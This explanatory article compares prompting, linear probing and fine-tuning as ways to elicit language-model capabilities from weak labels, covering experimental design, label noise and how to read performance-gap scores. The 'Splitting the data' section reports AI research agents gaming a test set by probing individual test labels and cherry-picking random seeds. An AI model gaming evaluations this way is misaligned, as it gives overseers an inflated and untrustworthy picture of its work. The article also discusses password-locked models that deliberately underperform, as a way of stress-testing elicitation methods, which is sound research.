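# Comparing prompting, linear probing and fine-tuning as ways to draw out a model's capabilities from weak supervision

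## Capabilities, weak labels and three ways to draw a capability out

Capability elicitation is the practice of getting a machine-learning model to show an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. It mostly concerns large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. The result, before any further training, is called a base model. Predicting text well takes skill at whatever the text is about, from arithmetic to law, but the model may not show that skill when asked. Researchers have three standard ways to bring it out: prompting, which rewrites the model's input; linear probing, which reads an answer from the model's internal state; and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. All three normally rely on examples with known answers, but good answers are often hard to get for the tasks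 where people most want a capable model.

### Having a capability and showing it

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B, Meta's small open-weight base model, could judge proposed solutions to school-maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each solution, the model had to complete the phrase "I think this Claim is" with True or False. Without examples, the base models in these tests often did no better than chance, even with a carefully tuned prompt. The researchers then used the model to label the solutions itself, searching for a set of labels in which it could predict each label from the others and no labels contradicted each other (two different answers to one problem cannot both be right). After fine-tuning on these labels, the model judged new solutions about as well as a copy trained on correct labels.

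Nobody had told the model which solutions were right, so it must already have had most of the ability to tell them apart. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) later failed to reproduce the search procedure on two other datasets, but their own much simpler procedure closed most of the same gap.

Cognitive scientists would describe the homework case in terms of competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is how much of that ability shows on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with one student who knows the material but fails the test from anxiety, and another who passes by cheating. According to the paper, people who study language models guard almost exclusively against the second kind of case, where a model is credited with an ability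 it lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case like the anxious student's, in which a base model cannot answer in the required format but assigns the right answer a higher probability than the other possible answers.

A working definition of a capability has to specify which prompts count. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs typical of the task, and possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to answer as a professional translator from French, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding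 and Sharadin, 2024) draws on the philosophy of human abilities to reach a similar definition, that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under either definition, one good prompt is enough to establish a capability, but no number of bad prompts can rule it out.

Greenblatt and colleagues' definition leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would uncover. A comparison that includes fine-tuning needs a wider definition, so a capability here is a task that the model can do well under some reasonable prompt or after light adjustment, whether or not it does so by default. The adjustment has to be light because enough training will teach a model almost anything. Measuring where eliciting stops and teaching starts is a separate problem.

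### Why good labels run short

A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as whether a solution is correct. A clean label is one that the experimenter treats as right. Sometimes clean labels are expensive. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) give the example of software security, where somebody has to sort secure code from subtly insecure code before anyone can draw out a model's ability to tell them apart. In other cases, money does not help because the task is too hard for the person judging it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted.

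Wen and colleagues measured one such shortfall. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. They used five annotators to estimate human accuracy on test posts at 60%, while a base model given clean labels to learn from reached 80%. The annotators also labelled 48 examples for use in prompts. These labels never contradicted one another, but only 53.8% were correct, barely better than guessing, so consistency is evidently not a sign that labels are good.

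Weak supervision means having only labels like these. There may be very few, such as a dozen from an expert when there is no budget for more. There may be many labels with random errors, or the errors may follow a pattern, as when annotators share a mistaken belief. Clean labels may exist only for easy cases. For example, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested them on solutions to maths problems. Or there may be no labels at all, as in the homework case.

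Noise and pattern do very different damage at the same error rate. Suppose that each weak label in a yes/no task is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the example. A perfect classifier then agrees with the labels on a share 1 − *e* of the examples, and a classifier that errs on a share *d* of them agrees on

1 − *e* − *d*(1 − 2*e*),

which is lower as long as *e* is under a half. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the perfect classifier agrees 80% of the time and one that errs on a tenth of examples agrees 74% of the time, so given enough labels the truth is still the best fit. Now suppose instead that the annotators get every solution with long working the wrong way round, and that such solutions make up a fifth of the data. The labels are 80% accurate as before. But a classifier that picks up the annotators' quirk agrees with every label and beats the truth by 20 points. More labels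 of this sort only make the wrong lesson clearer.

The weak supervisor is the source of the weak labels. In experiments, it is often a small model that stands in for a fallible human. The student is the stronger model whose capability the experimenter wants to draw out.

### What each method changes

Prompting changes only the input. In zero-shot prompting the model gets the question alone; in few-shot prompting a handful of labelled examples come first, with weak labels if necessary. For a yes/no task, the experimenter can score the model without reading any generated text. Canavan and colleagues do this by subtracting the log-probability of "No" as the next token from that of "Yes". Prompting needs fewer labels than any kind of training. In Mallen and Belrose's tests, few-shot prompts with weak labels performed best at the smallest budgets, but reached only 58% accuracy, and they expect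 the method to work mainly on tasks close to the pretraining text. Because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and includes only a few examples, there is little room to teach the model anything, so good performance is evidence that the model already had the capability.

A linear probe also leaves the model's weights frozen, but it uses the model's activations instead of its answer. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The experimenter records this list, *h*, for every labelled example and fits a linear classifier to it, choosing a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for one class and negative for the other.

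A probe, unlike a prompt, could recover information that exists inside the model but never reaches its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) looked for such information in three open-weight models, using about 1,700 factual questions. It compared how often the model's output probabilities and a probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe did better on all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

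Other results are less encouraging. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output-based signals improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.06 in AUROC (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one). For small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain in predicting correctness of about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that on standard tests, a probe on a model's own activations predicts that model's correctness no better than a probe on another model's activations. The paper suggests this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe could score well just by picking out the easy questions.

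Gekhman and colleagues' design partly protects against this because it ranks answers to the same question. But Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that the truthfulness signal differs between skills, so a probe that works on one kind of task may not work on another. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on reliable labels. A probe trained on weak labels would presumably extract less from the same activations.

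Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The experimenter repeatedly runs labelled examples through the model, measures how much its answers differ from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The adjustments can apply to all the weights or to a small added set, as in LoRA, which Mallen and Belrose used. Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning can use information that does not lie along a single direction in the activations.

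Fine-tuning can also draw out capabilities when nobody knows the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues showed this by training models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the demonstrations were often wrong, recovery remained incomplete no matter how many the researchers used.

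### Salience and the danger of copying

A student model trained on flawed labels often becomes more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. On standard language tasks, the student typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with clean labels. They call this fraction the performance gap recovered. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

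Their explanation is that pretraining has already given the student a good internal representation of, say, whether code follows instructions. The weak labels only have to point to that representation, so the student does not need to learn the task from the supervisor. The longer version of the paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), calls a concept like this salient, meaning that it is readily accessible in the model. It gauges salience in two rough ways, by how easily a prompt brings the concept out and by how well a linear probe can read it, and lists a good definition among the open problems. This is a little circular for anyone comparing prompting, probing and fine-tuning, because the first two are also used to measure the salience that should explain their success.

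There is some independent evidence, though. Before using any weak labels on the chatbot task, the OpenAI team trained the student on the raw text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This should make the subject more salient without giving away the answers, and it raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10–20%. Some replies may have come from humans or stronger models, however, so a little information could have leaked in. Wen and colleagues tested the reverse case, using a concept that no model could guess, a private liking for poems that mention the sun. Given pairs of poems and no labels, their method did no better than chance.

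Salience helps only when the salient concept is the one the experimenter wants. When Canavan and colleagues tried to label political statements by factual accuracy, nearly all their methods, including both prompts and probes, produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy.

The supervisor's mistakes can also be easy to learn, in which case the student learns to predict what the supervisor would say. Fine-tuning on weak labels rewards this. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly reproduces the supervisor's errors and recovers none of the gap. In the OpenAI experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they had copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer, but this result may be too optimistic about human supervision, because a small model's errors are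 hard to imitate, whereas a model trained on much of the internet has had ample practice at predicting human mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also ties the student's error to the quality of its supervisor and warns against training for too long.

### Reading a difference between two scores

If fine-tuning scores 80% on a task and few-shot prompting scores 70%, we can't conclude from the scores alone that fine-tuning draws out more of the model's capability. The fine-tuning run may have used thousands of labels and the prompt only eight. The labels in the prompt may also have hardly mattered. Shrivastava and colleagues found that few-shot prompts with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many clean labels.

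A low zero-shot score may also come from a badly formatted prompt. On the blog-post task, Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and 80% with clean labels, leaving 15 points for an elicitation method to recover. Shrivastava and colleagues reran it and got about 75% and 78%, a gap of only about 3 points. They are unsure why the results differ but suspect the prompt format contributed. The original format ended in a stray space. Llama models normally treat a space as the start of the next word, and they tend to continue such a prompt with a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain.

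So when two methods score differently, is the difference due to the method, to the labels, or to the way somebody ran the test?

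## Setting up the test: weak labels, floor, ceiling and score

Separating these causes takes an experiment in which the experimenter has the right answers but withholds them from the method under test. The standard design comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on clean labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label examples it has not seen, and train the student on those labels.
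3. Train a second copy of the student on clean labels. Its score is the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues mostly used fine-tuning, but steps 2 and 3 also apply to prompting and linear probing. The experimenter prompts the student with weakly labelled examples, or fits a probe to them, and then repeats the run with clean labels.

### Splitting the data

The supervisor has to label new examples because it may have memorised the answers to its training examples, and the weak labels would then overstate its ability. Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They had turned each multiple-choice question into several yes/no examples, so they also kept all examples from one question in the same half. Otherwise the supervisor could have learned the answer to a question in training and then labelled other examples from that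 question.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with open models, lists four splits:

| Split | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | Clean | Training the supervisor |
| Student's training set | Weak | Training the student |
| Validation set | Weak | Deciding when to stop training the student |
| Test set | Clean | Scoring every model |

The ceiling model needs clean labels too, and experimenters get them from different places. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used one set of 4,000 clean examples for both the supervisor and the ceiling, and a different 4,000 for the weak labels. This requires fewer clean labels, but the student and the ceiling then differ in their examples as well as their labels. That should hardly matter with thousands of random examples, but when a prompt holds only eight, the choice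 of examples could change the score by itself. It is therefore safer to give the ceiling the student's own examples with clean labels.

The form of the labels can also favour one method. In the OpenAI language tasks, the supervisor's label was a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. Fine-tuning and probing can use that number directly, including its information about which labels are doubtful, whereas a few-shot prompt normally includes only a word such as "Yes". Rounding every label to yes or no removes this difference.

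The two models should differ enough in capability to leave a performance gap to recover. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student. They wanted a substantial gap between the models, a supervisor that beat chance on their tasks, and training runs short enough to repeat often.

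Their project also shows how repeated scoring makes a test set less reliable. They let AI agents search for better training methods and submit predictions for scoring without limit, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Human researchers can overfit in the same way, though more slowly. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against clean labels many times during development, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

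### Where the weak labels come from

A small model is the most convenient weak supervisor. It can label any task that has a dataset, it needs no annotators, and the experimenter can make the labels better or worse by changing the model's size. But its mistakes may be harder to copy than a person's.

A still simpler method is random flipping, in which the experimenter reverses some of the clean labels at random. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) describes two versions. In uniform flipping, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In class-conditional flipping, the chance depends on the true class, so insecure programs might be mislabeled more often than secure ones. Real annotators make more mistakes on hard examples than on easy ones, but neither version reproduces this pattern.

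Labels from people are more realistic. Burns and colleagues left them to future work, suggesting people who label outside their expertise. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show one way to collect them. They paid crowdworkers to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes, with three workers per image, and kept the existing clean labels for comparison. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote cut the error rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one raised it to 40%. One round of annotation therefore produced labels at three levels of quality. Workers confused some pairs of classes, such as trucks and cars, far more often than most others. Training methods designed for noisy labels also worked less well on these labels than on synthetic ones.

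Another option is to label only the easy cases, where the labels can be trusted. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with prompting, probing and fine-tuning. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps, then trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Training on easy questions usually gave 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard questions gave over no training. They also found that easy data can be the better choice when labels on hard questions cost more or contain more mistakes.

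Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result on chess. Fine-tuning on easy puzzles raised the average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as with no training, or slightly worse. The measure of difficulty may matter here. When the same team asked GPT-4 to rank questions by difficulty, it tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context made some of them easy for small models.

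Easy-only labels contain no errors, so they test whether a method extends beyond its examples but not whether it resists wrong labels. A method could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so their results should stay separate.

### Why errors that depend on the example do more damage

In a yes/no task, two error rates describe the labels. In the notation of *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), ρ₊ is the chance that a true positive gets a negative label, and ρ₋ is the chance that a true negative gets a positive one. Suppose first that both rates are the same for every example in a class. With enough data, a student that fits the labels perfectly gives each true positive a probability of 1 − ρ₊ and each true negative a probability of ρ₋. Positives therefore rank above negatives whenever

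ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1.

For example, annotators might miss 60% of insecure programs and wrongly flag 10% of secure ones. The student would then give insecure programs a 40% chance of being insecure and secure programs a 10% chance. Those probabilities are wrong, but every insecure program scores higher than every secure one, so lowering the cut-off from 50% to 25% would classify every program correctly.

The error rates can also vary with the example, *x*, in which case we write them as ρ₊(*x*) and ρ₋(*x*). For instance, a blurry X-ray is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one. Suppose that annotators recognise a certain kind of faint tumour only 20% of the time, and mistake a certain harmless shadow for a tumour 40% of the time. A student that fits these labels ranks the shadow above the tumour, so no cut-off can classify both correctly.

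The experiments in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) support this. Classifiers withstood uniform and class-dependent label flips up to a tipping point, then failed abruptly. When the errors depended on an example's features and fell on the clearest cases, accuracy dropped significantly even at low error rates. Standard corrections for label noise mostly failed under similar conditions. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), one reason is that many corrections set aside examples that seem mislabelled, and mislabelled examples are harder to tell from correctly labelled ones when the errors depend on the example.

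### Equal accuracy, different students

Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by changing the errors while keeping label accuracy fixed. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a model's activations for science questions. The supervisor had access to only some of the activations, while the student had access to all of them and could therefore copy the supervisor exactly. The student was little more accurate than its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same overall accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student came close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had apparently removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's.

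In a second experiment, they fine-tuned students on six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a small model, and another had random errors. In the other four, the errors fell on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions the ceiling model was least sure about, or the questions it got right with the most confidence. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between the sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's errors. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

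A third experiment made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student for its own answer. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. A comparison that uses only random label flips will therefore make methods look better than they would with a human supervisor.

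*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their initial errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, falling to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This remaining correlation is modest and doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that the supervisor's accuracy is not the only important factor in how much a student gains.

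Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain what this could be. Their analysis covers students that learn linearly, such as a linear probe on frozen activations, and measures mistakes by squared error. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error has a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the rest:

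supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = error with clean labels + inherited part.

Suppose supervisor A has an error of 10 and the student would inherit 1 of it, while supervisor B has an error of 5 and the student would inherit 4. Supervisor A's error is twice as large, but it produces the better student. The paper constructs two situations in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For a single supervisor, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) had already linked the student's improvement to filtering. If the student can represent the true answer, its improvement over the supervisor is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the weak labels after training.

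Unlabelled data cannot show how much of the error a student will inherit. Li and Cai describe two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical, and only the true labels differ. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces error in the first world and increases it in the second, and distinguishing the two worlds requires clean labels.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice, because all the experiments are synthetic and the theory covers fine-tuning only in a simplified linear form. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors had a structure and 0.70 when they pointed equally in all directions. This is still a reason to distrust a comparison of methods that relies on one supervisor. A probe and a fine-tuned model can represent different things, so they may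 filter the same labels differently, and changing the supervisor could change which method performs better. Repeating the comparison with a second supervisor, or with a second pattern of errors at the same accuracy, would test for this.

### The score and its two floors

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, since 74% might be nearly perfect on one and poor on another. The usual solution is the performance gap recovered (PGR), counted from a chosen floor:

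PGR = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A student at the floor scores 0 and a student at the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. The score can also be negative or exceed 1.

Burns and colleagues use the supervisor's score as the floor, while Hase and colleagues use the student's zero-shot score and call the resulting measure "supervision gap recovered". They chose this floor because, in their experiments, the larger model did far better zero-shot than a smaller one trained on clean labels.

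The choice of floor can change the score a great deal. Averaged over the 180 training runs in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the student started at 75.1% and the supervisor scored 79.2%. The student reached 82.5% after training on the supervisor's labels and 86.3% after training on clean labels. If the floor is the supervisor's score, the student recovered 3.3 of 7.1 points, or 46%. If the floor is the student's own starting score, the same results give a recovery of 7.4 of 11.2 points, or 66%.

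When the student starts above its supervisor, using the supervisor's score as the floor can credit a method for performance the student already had. If the supervisor scores 60, the untrained student 75 and the ceiling is 85, a method that leaves the student unchanged recovers 60% of the gap measured from the supervisor's score, but 0% measured from the student's. Something similar happened with the OpenAI chess puzzles, where some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than an untrained model of the same size.

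A zero-shot score can also be misleadingly low. If a formatting mistake lowers it, as the stray space may have done in the blog-post test, any method that happens to correct the mistake gets credit for drawing out a capability. The zero-shot prompt therefore needs as much care as the methods compared with it.

Measuring from the student's floor is closer to the purpose of comparing elicitation methods, because it shows whether the weak labels brought out anything that simply asking the student the question did not. Measuring from the supervisor's floor shows whether the student outperformed its supervisor. If a paper reports only one of these scores, readers can calculate the other as long as they have the raw scores.

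*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a practical baseline, a student trained directly on the clean labels used to train the supervisor. If this student outperforms the one trained on weak labels, the experimenter should have skipped the weak labels.

### Two ceilings and a reversed ranking

Different methods reach different scores with clean labels. On a subset of the OpenAI language tasks, probes trained on clean labels averaged 72% and fine-tuned models 82%. An experimenter comparing the two must decide whether to give each method its own ceiling or use the higher one for both, and this choice can reverse their ranking.

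In an invented example, the supervisor scores 60 on a task. A probe reaches 75 with clean labels and 72 with weak labels. Fine-tuning reaches 85 with clean labels and 74 with weak labels.

| | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (floor) | 60 | 60 |
| Score with weak labels | 72 | 74 |
| Score with clean labels | 75 | 85 |
| PGR, own ceiling | 12/15 = 80% | 14/25 = 56% |
| PGR, shared ceiling of 85 | 12/25 = 48% | 14/25 = 56% |

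The probe seems far better than fine-tuning when each method is compared with its own ceiling, but fine-tuning does better when both are compared with the shared ceiling. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much accuracy a method loses because the labels are weak, which is only 3 points for the probe and 11 for fine-tuning. The second measures how much of the model's known capability each method draws out. Fine-tuning is the better choice for someone who needs the most accurate classifier today, while someone who expects even worse labels might reasonably prefer the probe.

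A real example has the same structure but compares two students instead of two methods. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%, to supervise linear probes on two newer vision models. The probe on the first model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The probe on the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The second student was more accurate but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was further above AlexNet's score.

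Canavan and colleagues give each family of methods its own ceiling. The ceiling for prompting uses correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and the ceiling for probing is a probe trained on correct labels. The ceiling should also include any extra step the student gets. When the OpenAI team began by training its student on raw conversations, it did the same for the ceiling model, because the step also helped with clean labels. Comparing the improved student with the old ceiling would have exaggerated how much of the gap the student had closed.

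Even a fair ceiling is only an estimate of what the model can do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict which replies people prefer. On familiar data, the best weakly supervised method beat the clean-label ceiling by an average of 0.11 points. On unfamiliar data, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on clean labels for that data. A model trained on clean labels for the original data fell short by almost as much, and the weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of the gap. If the ceiling were trained on the new data, the shortfall in PGR would mostly reflect the change of data rather than weak supervision.

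A student can also exceed the ceiling by learning from its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looked at test questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the clean-label student did not. Students trained on weak labels got 42% of these right, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of the 42% may be due to chance, because two training runs on the same clean labels would also disagree on some questions. To the extent that the paper's explanation is right, part of the recovered gap comes from teaching rather than elicitation.

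No single ratio settles these questions, so a comparison should report the raw scores of the supervisor, the zero-shot student, and each method with weak and with clean labels. It should also give each method's PGR against both its own ceiling and the shared one. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead of PGR, on the grounds that accuracy gives a more detailed picture.

### Small gaps, and accuracy against AUROC

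When the floor and ceiling are close together, small changes in the student's score cause large changes in PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) paired two models of similar ability, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On school-maths problems the supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%, so a change of one point in the student's score would move its PGR by 100 percentage points. A score of 12% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about one point too, using the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an accuracy *p* on *n* questions. On two other datasets the supervisor scored above the ceiling, and the paper treats PGR as invalid there.

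The floor and ceiling are themselves measurements with errors. If all three scores have independent standard errors of size *s*, and the gap is *G*, the standard error of a PGR of *r* is approximately

(*s*/*G*) × √(1 + *r*² + (1 − *r*)²).

When *s* is one point and half the gap is recovered, this comes to 5 percentage points for a gap of 25 points and 41 for a gap of 3. Published error bars may be too narrow if they leave out the uncertainty in the floor and ceiling. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 for one student and a PGR of 42.1% ± 4.2. The second error is the first divided by the gap of about 21 points, which treats the floor and ceiling as exact. The three errors are rarely independent, because the models answer the same questions. Resampling the test questions many times and recomputing all three scores each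 time accounts for this, but measuring how much the training itself varies still requires repeated training runs.

When PGR is averaged over tasks, one task with a tiny gap between floor and ceiling can dominate the result. Burns and colleagues used the median instead. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three models were almost perfect on them, and left some extremely low values out of a graph of probe results. Leaving out uninformative datasets is reasonable, but the experimenter should set a minimum gap before seeing how the methods perform. Averaging the raw scores first and then calculating a single PGR also reduces the effect of tiny gaps.

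The same models can have different PGRs depending on the score used to calculate them. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, while EleutherAI used AUROC, which depends only on how a classifier ranks the examples. The two scores can give very different PGRs, as in the example of the annotators who missed 60% of insecure programs. On a balanced test set, their labels have an accuracy of 65% and an AUROC of 0.65. The student ranks every insecure program above every secure one, but with a cut-off at 50% it calls them all secure and gets half of them wrong. If the ceiling is perfect, the student's PGR is −43% by accuracy and 100% by AUROC.

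AUROC is a better measure of whether a method has found the relevant information, while accuracy is a better measure of whether its answers are usable as they stand. The difference is likely to matter most for prompting, since a base model may tend to answer "Yes" whatever the question, whereas training on balanced labels tends to correct this bias. But AUROC can hide some help from clean labels. For probes trained without any labels, Canavan and colleagues used the clean labels to choose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, so even a random probe could not score below 0.5. An experimenter with weak labels can instead choose the direction that agrees with most of them, as long as the labels are better than chance.

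## Running the prompting test and its random-label control

Prompting is the quickest of the three methods to test because it needs no training and each answer takes a single pass through the model. It is also easy to get wrong, so the experimenter needs a fixed procedure and a control to measure how much of any improvement comes from the labels.

### Building and scoring the prompt

The true-or-false format that Wen and colleagues used is easy to score. A test in this format goes as follows:

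1. Choose two answer words, such as "True" and "False", and write a template that ends just before the answer.
2. Draw some examples from the student's training set, put each into the template and add its weak label.
3. Shuffle the examples and place the test question after them, without an answer.
4. Run the model once and record the probability of each answer word as the next token.
5. Repeat with other draws of examples and average the results.

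The score for a test question *x* is

*s*(*x*) = log P("True") − log P("False"),

and the model's answer is "True" if the score is positive. If "True" has a probability of 30% and "False" 10%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. It would be the same at 3% and 1%, because the subtraction ignores every other word. This is useful with base models, which may continue a prompt in all sorts of ways. But when the two answer words together have only a tiny probability, something is probably wrong with the template.

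The experimenter also has to decide which token counts as the answer. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) scored 15 models on multiple-choice questions both with the space at the end of the prompt, leaving the bare letter as the answer, and with the space as part of the answer token. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, all 15 models did better when the space was part of the answer token. The gains there were under three points, but on another dataset one of the largest models gained more than 11. The choice also changed which model scored highest on MMLU. Putting five examples in the prompt did not remove the effect.

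The end of a prompt forces a token boundary, and *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) explains that this biases the model's prediction. The stray space in Wen and colleagues' template is an example. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed it, zero-shot accuracy rose slightly and accuracy with randomly labelled examples rose more. A formatting fault can therefore lower the scores of two prompts and also distort the comparison between them.

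Even a well-formatted prompt may favour one answer whatever the question. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) traces this bias to the examples in the prompt and to the model's tendency to predict words that were common in pretraining. A simple correction for balanced classes is to average *s*(*x*) over many unlabelled questions and subtract that average from every score. This can change accuracy a good deal, but it doesn't change AUROC if every prompt uses the same examples, because subtracting a constant from all the scores preserves their ranking.

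### Choices that move the result

Other formatting choices besides the final space also affect results. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) compared 320 formats that differed in details such as spacing and separators. For Llama 2 70B with one example in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst format had a median of 17 points across 53 tasks and a maximum of 88. With five examples, a quarter of the tasks still had a gap of at least 31 points. The paper tested old models, but *Mind the Gap* found the smaller effect of the final space in models from 2025 too. Every condition in a comparison should use the same template, and it is safer to choose several templates in advance and report the spread of results than to rely on one.

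The balance of labels can matter even more. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave six small base models eight examples, each pairing a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" with the label "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% for balanced labels. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so an accuracy of 0% means that the model always answered "cat", which would give about 50% on a balanced test. The largest model's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight.

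Such prompts can easily arise by accident. If only a tenth of programs are insecure, eight programs drawn at random will all be secure 43% of the time. Drawing equal numbers of programs with each weak label avoids this, but makes the labels in the prompt less accurate. Suppose the supervisor classifies 90% of secure programs and 90% of insecure ones correctly. Half of the programs it labels insecure would then be secure, because secure programs are so much more common. Only about 74% of the labels in a balanced prompt would be right.

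Examples also show the model which answers are possible. When Liu labelled the animals with five nonsense words, four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. The examples should therefore use exactly the answer words that the experimenter scores.

Liu also applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. Halfway through a small Llama model, the right answer scored higher than the wrong one nearly 100% of the time, even with eight "cat" labels, but later layers overrode it. This suggests that a probe could succeed where a badly balanced prompt fails. The evidence is weak because the test included only dogs, so a layer that always favoured "dog" would look just as good.

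The order of the examples is simpler to handle. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that order matters less in long prompts, but that grouping examples with the same label still hurts performance. Reshuffling the examples for each draw deals with both problems.

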